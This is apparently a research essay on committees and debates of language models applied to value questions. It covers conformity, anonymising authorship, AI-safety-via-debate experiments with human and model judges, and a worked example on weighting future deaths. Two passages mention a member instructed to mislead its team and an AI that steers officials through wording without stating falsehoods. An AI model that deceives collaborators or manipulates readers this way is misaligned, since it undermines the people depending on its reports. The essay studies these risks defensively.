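The compromises that diluted expert advice also protected teams from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one member to mislead the others in the ranking tasks, the teams' results were barely worse. But Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found in *When collaboration fails* that a single persuasive bad member can mislead a group.

Making every member harder to persuade is a crude defence. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, one member disagrees with all the others. The lone member is right on 30 questions and the group is right on 70. If the lone member persuades the group 60% of the time when right and 20% of the time when wrong, discussion corrects 18 answers and spoils 14, for a net gain of four. If everyone were half as easy to persuade, discussion would correct nine and spoil seven, for a net gain of only two. Making everyone harder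 to persuade helps only if discussion was spoiling more answers than it corrected.

A better measure blocks wrong arguments more than right ones. If hiding labels had the same proportional effects here as in the Qwen medical test, the group would correct about 15 answers and spoil 5, a net gain of about 10. Those effects come from one model reading one peer, so the size of the gain is only illustrative.

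### Measures that work without an answer key

On value questions, a committee can collect private first answers, hide who wrote each answer, use several models, limit discussion to a round or two, and record a vote instead of demanding consensus. It can't use methods that need a known correct answer, such as training agents to be confident only when they are right, checking which member was correct, or searching for the most accurate mix of agreeable and stubborn agents.

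Most of the evidence for these measures comes from questions with known answers, so we are partly assuming that they also help with value questions. The case for hiding authorship is the strongest, because a moral argument is equally sound whether it comes from an agent or its identical copy. Selecting varied starting answers can bring a neglected view into the discussion, but it is riskier because it also makes a rare view look common.

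Mixing models is harder to evaluate without an answer key, because researchers can see how often the models' first answers agree but not whether they agree because of a shared bias. A mixed committee may still drift if its members lean the same way, and none of the discussion rules can remove a leaning that every member already has. Raising the temperature isn't a dependable remedy either, since experiments have given conflicting results on whether it weakens conformity.

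| Failure | Measure | Evidence | Needs an answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members start with the same mistake | Mix models that behave differently | Modest gains, but nine models counted as about two voters | No, except to measure shared errors |
| Nobody proposes the right answer | Select varied starting answers | Right answers present more often; mixed effect on final accuracy | No |
| Members build on the first answer | Collect private first answers | 3.3-point gain on one set of questions | No |
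| Agents favour an answer because of who wrote it | Hide authorship | 64% fewer harmful changes and 15% fewer helpful ones in one test | No |
| Weak answers count as much as strong ones | Train agents to give and use accurate confidence scores | Average gains of 1.3 and 2.0 points | Yes |
| Everyone agrees too readily | Include stubborn agents | Gains of about a point at most | Yes, to find the best mix |
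| Members feel pressure to agree | Vote instead of requiring consensus | Better on some tasks and worse on others | No |
| Errors spread during long discussions | Limit the number of rounds | Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds | No |
| The group dilutes expert knowledge | Name the expert | Gains of 0 to 12 points on exam questions; none on the shipwreck task | Yes, or a reliable track record |

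## What can a committee of models contribute to a question of value?

A committee of models can list considerations, explain where and why its members disagree, and give a verdict. Without an answer key, a reader can check most of the considerations, some of the explanation and very little of the verdict.

A reader can judge each item on a list separately. If one agent in ten notices that a proposed rule would forbid something everyone accepts, the reader can confirm it, and it doesn't matter that the other nine missed it. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) argue that philosophical arguments are easier to evaluate than the conclusions they support. They rated 951 critiques of short texts on how central each critique's target was and how successfully the critique attacked it.

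One text recommended approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly rather than strategically. A critique replied that voters must still decide strategically whether to approve their second choice. Four raters scored this critique between 0.27 and 0.35 out of 1 overall, judging it a reasonable point about a less central issue. They could agree on this without agreeing about approval voting. However, the raters were a small group and Cooper rated nearly everything, so other philosophers might agree less.

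A committee of models can map which premises lead to which answers. Two agents that disagree about eating meat may agree that animals suffer but disagree about whether a painless death harms an animal. A reader can check that these premises lead to different answers. The map is weaker evidence of why the agents answered as they did, since Batra and colleagues found that agents often settle on an answer before writing their reasons.

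A committee's verdict shows what these models conclude under this procedure. It is evidence about the value question only if the committee is more likely to reach that verdict when the verdict is right than when it is wrong. If a committee would endorse a view 80% of the time whether or not the view was right, its endorsement is not evidence for the view. Researchers can estimate these probabilities for exam questions but not for value questions.

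### Finding objections and judging them

The strongest argument for a committee is that it finds more objections than one model would. Suppose each of five agents has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If they are so alike that they amount to only two independent agents, the chance is 51%. Extra members can improve a list of objections even when they hardly improve a vote, because only one agent needs to raise an objection.

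Private answers would provide most of that benefit without any discussion. Discussion could also catch invalid steps and expose hidden premises in arguments. Cooper and colleagues include an argument that seems to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique is that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters scored the mistaken critique between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters scored the better critique between 0.95 and 1.

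Another member might have corrected Claude, or might have made the same mistake. Across the dataset, the best model tested, GPT-5, had a ranking error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. This measure counts the pairs of critiques that a model puts in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs whose human scores were far apart. Newer and larger models generally did better, so the models of late 2026 may well have improved further. Letting the same model reason for longer made little difference. The scores may overstate the models' ability, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong, and a model could learn to recognize their style.

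### Three objections to committees

The members' shared training may leave the same gap in all their lists. Wei Dai argues in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* that training a model to serve people could distort its philosophy. Nobody has settled what values are, so a careful reasoner should be unsure whether serving people is always right. Training that discourages this doubt might push a model toward the view that there are no objective moral truths, since that view conflicts least with doing what people want. If every member had been trained this way, perhaps none would raise the doubt.

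Dai says he is still unsure about this argument. In a reply, one reader suggests using different systems to research philosophy and to act on people's behalf. A committee's organizers can also compare its list of considerations with published philosophy, which would expose some gaps, but not considerations that human philosophers have also missed.

Another objection is that persuasiveness is not a reliable sign of truth, as the earlier experiments showed. This is a serious problem if the committee gives a verdict, but less serious if it produces a list, provided that the organizers keep objections that persuaded no one and a person then checks them.

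The hardest objection to answer is that, on a value question, there may be no correct committee member to persuade the others. On questions with answer keys, Zhao and colleagues found that correct arguments moved agents more than incorrect ones did, which is a reason to expect discussion to help. Nobody can run that test on a whole moral view, because it has no answer key. But moral arguments also contain mistakes of fact and logic, which an agent can correctly identify. Correcting them rules out some positions but leaves others, because two valid arguments can start from incompatible premises.

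### Debate before a judge

The committees described so far mostly exchange answers and then vote or try to agree. In debate, two agents instead argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for training AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. The agents take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.

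Because only one agent can win, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If one presents a thousand-line calculation with an error, the other can point to the faulty line, and the judge has to check only that line. Irving and colleagues compare this with a result from computer science. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can solve problems in a class called NP, whose solutions come with a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. In a small test, agents competed to convince a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels, and the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

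Later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize this history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no such private information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

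Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat in these comparisons. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges do worse with consultancy than with debate when experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agree more with stronger consultants, so a more capable consultant can make them less accurate.

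Recent results with human judges are encouraging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. Carro and colleagues had people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. People in this second study were still wrong 42.4% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 50% for guessing.

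The human judges' combined choices, with more weight given to confident judges, were 45.8% accurate before the debates and 65.3% accurate after them. Having judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

The results were mixed when the judges were language models. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of the small Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also formed panels of seven model judges and instructed some members to hold a false belief about the topic. The table shows what happened when the panels discussed the debates.

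| | Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Seven judges drawn from five models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before → after discussion | 50.9% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 64.3% |
| Outnumbered judges who gave up the right answer | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Outnumbered judges who gave up the wrong answer | 8.6% | 27.8% |

This is some of the best evidence for mixed committees, because judges in the mixed panels were more strongly drawn to the right answer. But those judges also had different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

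### Do these gains carry over to values?

Debate helps a judge by narrowing a large dispute to a point the judge can check. On a value question, there may be no such point. In a debate about eating fish, the judge can look at evidence on whether fish feel pain, but if the dispute narrows to whether a painless death harms a fish, the judge has to rely on a moral opinion, and another judge might hold the opposite one.

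An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that this happens. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions before a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a question was debated again by different debaters, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. The researchers think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. But some of the sides it favoured may have had the better case, since the questions included dilemmas with fairly clear answers.

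Debaters won more often when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. The researchers see this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' leanings, and would then have favoured those sides whatever anyone said. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side their writers favoured, it rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant, even though debaters won less often with such arguments.

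When the prompt described a judge who disagreed with the debaters, they often chose to argue for the judge's side. When one agent spoke after the other, the second speaker had an advantage, as in some of the moral debates described earlier.

These results give little reason to trust a model's ruling on a value question. Debate still has an advantage over a committee that seeks agreement, because it guarantees each side an advocate. An organizer could use debate to find the best arguments for both sides and leave the decision to a person.

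### Councils of models

A council can also vote without debate. To avoid relying on one model's taste in a subjective task, *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models write a test of emotional intelligence, respond to its descriptions of conflicts between people, and rank one another's responses. A larger council dilutes a bias that only one member has, such as a preference for its own writing. But if all 20 members prefer long, sympathetic replies, the council will reward them, and its ranking can't show whether such replies help anyone. The researchers also simulated smaller councils to see how much each extra judge adds.

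*When Models Choose the Question* (2026) lets a group of models choose which philosophical questions to discuss, and tracks whose questions and conclusions the group selects. Most members have personas based on Aristotle's virtues, and one has no assigned values. Tracking the questions is useful because the choice of question can decide which position a group reaches, as in Sunstein's example about jobs and feminism. A member that usually sets the agenda could have a lot of influence without changing anyone's answer.

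### Can AI systems do philosophy well?

How much a committee can contribute also depends on how good its members are at philosophy, and on whether anyone can tell how good they are. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can check by experiment or proof from "conceptual research", which they can check only by thinking and arguing about it. His main example of conceptual research is philosophy, but he also includes parts of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. For instance, researchers may have to judge an argument that a new system is safe before they can observe what the system does.

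Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual research, although philosophers agree reasonably well on which arguments are good. He would automate experimental research first, then use it to test ways of checking conceptual research. In one proposed test, researchers plant a subtle flaw in a philosophical argument, find people who miss it, and see whether AI assistance helps them find it. The same test would suit a committee of models, because the organizers would know what the flaw is. It would measure how well the committee finds flaws, but not whether its moral views are right.

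*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that training AI systems to win human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. It also warns that even if every piece of research is correct, people may combine the pieces wrongly because they overlook shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate solve this second problem. The problem also affects value questions, where ten arguments may all depend on the same intuition about fairness.

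In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares philosophy with the hands that early image generators drew badly. Good examples of both were scarce in the training data. But anyone can spot a hand with six fingers, and photographers can take more pictures of hands, whereas there is no quick way to recognize good philosophy or produce more of it. He fears that AI systems will become skilled at making bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. One reader objected that people would notice incompetent philosophy and refuse to rely on it, and that telling good work from work that merely looks good is a general problem in AI training. Dai replied that his uncertainty on many of these points leaves a lot of room for risk. Image generators have since become much better at hands, which fits his view that hands were the easier problem.

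Matthew Adelstein is more optimistic. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gives about a 60% chance that AI systems could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that people already know things they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age, so an AI system might learn such things too. He also describes two ways of building better AI philosophers.

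- **An escalating ladder.** Human philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning rather than their conclusions. The best systems grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can recognize philosophy better than its own. In a Forethought interview, Fin Moorhouse doubted that it would work as well as it needs to.
- **Testing ways of reasoning.** Carl Shulman's proposal is to train systems that reason by different rules, see which are most accurate on questions with known answers, and then ask those about philosophy. Adelstein acknowledges that good reasoning may not be enough if a system starts from the wrong moral intuitions.

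Adelstein would also treat agreement between very different systems as evidence that they have found the truth. That is sound if the systems are independent, but today's models have too much in common for their agreement to be strong evidence. A deeper difficulty, which Carlsmith raises in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is that experiments never give feedback on ethics, and there may be no objectively correct way to extend human values to new cases. If there isn't, the aim would be for AI systems to reason in ways people would endorse on reflection, and different people might endorse different ways.

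### A worked example: how much do future people count?

Suppose a city asks a committee how much a death 200 years from now should count compared with a death today, where 1 means equally and 0 means not at all. The organizers specify that the future people will exist whatever the city does and that the city could certainly prevent either death. These conditions exclude the questions of whether it is good to create more people and how well anyone can predict the future.

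The committee has six agents, two from each of three models. The figures below are invented to show how the procedure works.

1. Each agent gives a sealed answer, with the premise it depends on.
2. The software removes the names and shows every agent all the answers and reasons, in random order.
3. Each agent answers again in private and states which premise, if any, it has given up.
4. As a reflection control, a fresh copy of each agent sees only its own sealed answer and reconsiders.

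| Agent | Premise behind the sealed answer | Sealed answer | After exchange | After reflection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | When people live matters no more than where they live | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Same as A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| D | Deaths count 1% less for each year of delay, as money does | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |
| E | We owe more to people who share our institutions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
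| F | Same as E | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Support for full weight rises from two agents to five during discussion. Discussion can account for at most the changes by D and F, because C also moves to full weight in the reflection control, after noticing that the question has already ruled out extinction.

D's premise gives a death in 200 years a weight of 1/1.01²⁰⁰, or 0.14, so one death today would count as much as about seven deaths then. Another agent objects that people discount money because they can invest it and have more later, which doesn't imply that a later death matters less. D says this objection changed its mind, and F says A's premise changed its mind.

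The organizers test both claims on fresh copies. A copy of D that sees only the objection moves to 1. A copy of F that sees only A's premise stays at 0.5, but another copy that sees only the others' answers moves to 1. The objection was enough to move D, while F seems to have conformed. Of the three agents that changed their answers, only one needed another agent's argument. With real models, the organizers would have to repeat every step many times, because a single copy might change its answer by chance.

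The list now includes a misreading of the question and a doubtful comparison with money, and a person can check both. The map shows that the remaining disagreement is about whether sharing institutions creates stronger duties. The verdict is five to one for full weight, but two of those five are copies of one model and share a premise, and F adds no new reason.

### When to act on the result

Suppose the city can spend its money on safer storage for toxic waste, which would prevent 30 deaths 200 years from now, or on a clinic that would prevent ten deaths today. Storage is the better choice if a future death counts for more than 0.33 times as much as a death today. At E's weight of 0.5, the 30 deaths count as 15, so E and the majority both favour storage. The clinic is the better choice only at D's original weight, where the 30 deaths count as about four. If city officials have checked the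 objection to D's premise and agree with it, they have a good reason to choose storage without settling the dispute between E and the others.

If storage would prevent only 15 deaths, the threshold rises to 0.67, and E's premise favours the clinic. The five-to-one vote doesn't justify overruling E, and neither would a unanimous vote, high confidence or a moving transcript, because a group of similar models can produce all of these even when its view is wrong. The officials would have to decide for themselves whether people owe more to those who share their institutions, and explain that choice to the people it affects.

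Before relying on the committee even in the easier case, they should run it again with a reworded question, reordered reasons and different models. If the recommendation changes, they shouldn't act on it until they know why. If it stays the same, they have ruled out some chance effects of the procedure, but not a bias that all the models share. They should also have an expert check the estimates of 30 and ten deaths, since an error there could matter more than the moral disagreement.

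How much checking is enough depends on whether the city can reverse the decision. It can move money back next year if someone finds a better objection, but it can't easily retrieve waste sealed underground. Carlsmith's concern about manipulation also applies to the report the officials read. An AI that can predict how people will respond to different wordings could steer them without stating anything false. The officials can partly guard against this by reading the sealed answers before the committee's summary, and by having a different model write the best case for the clinic.
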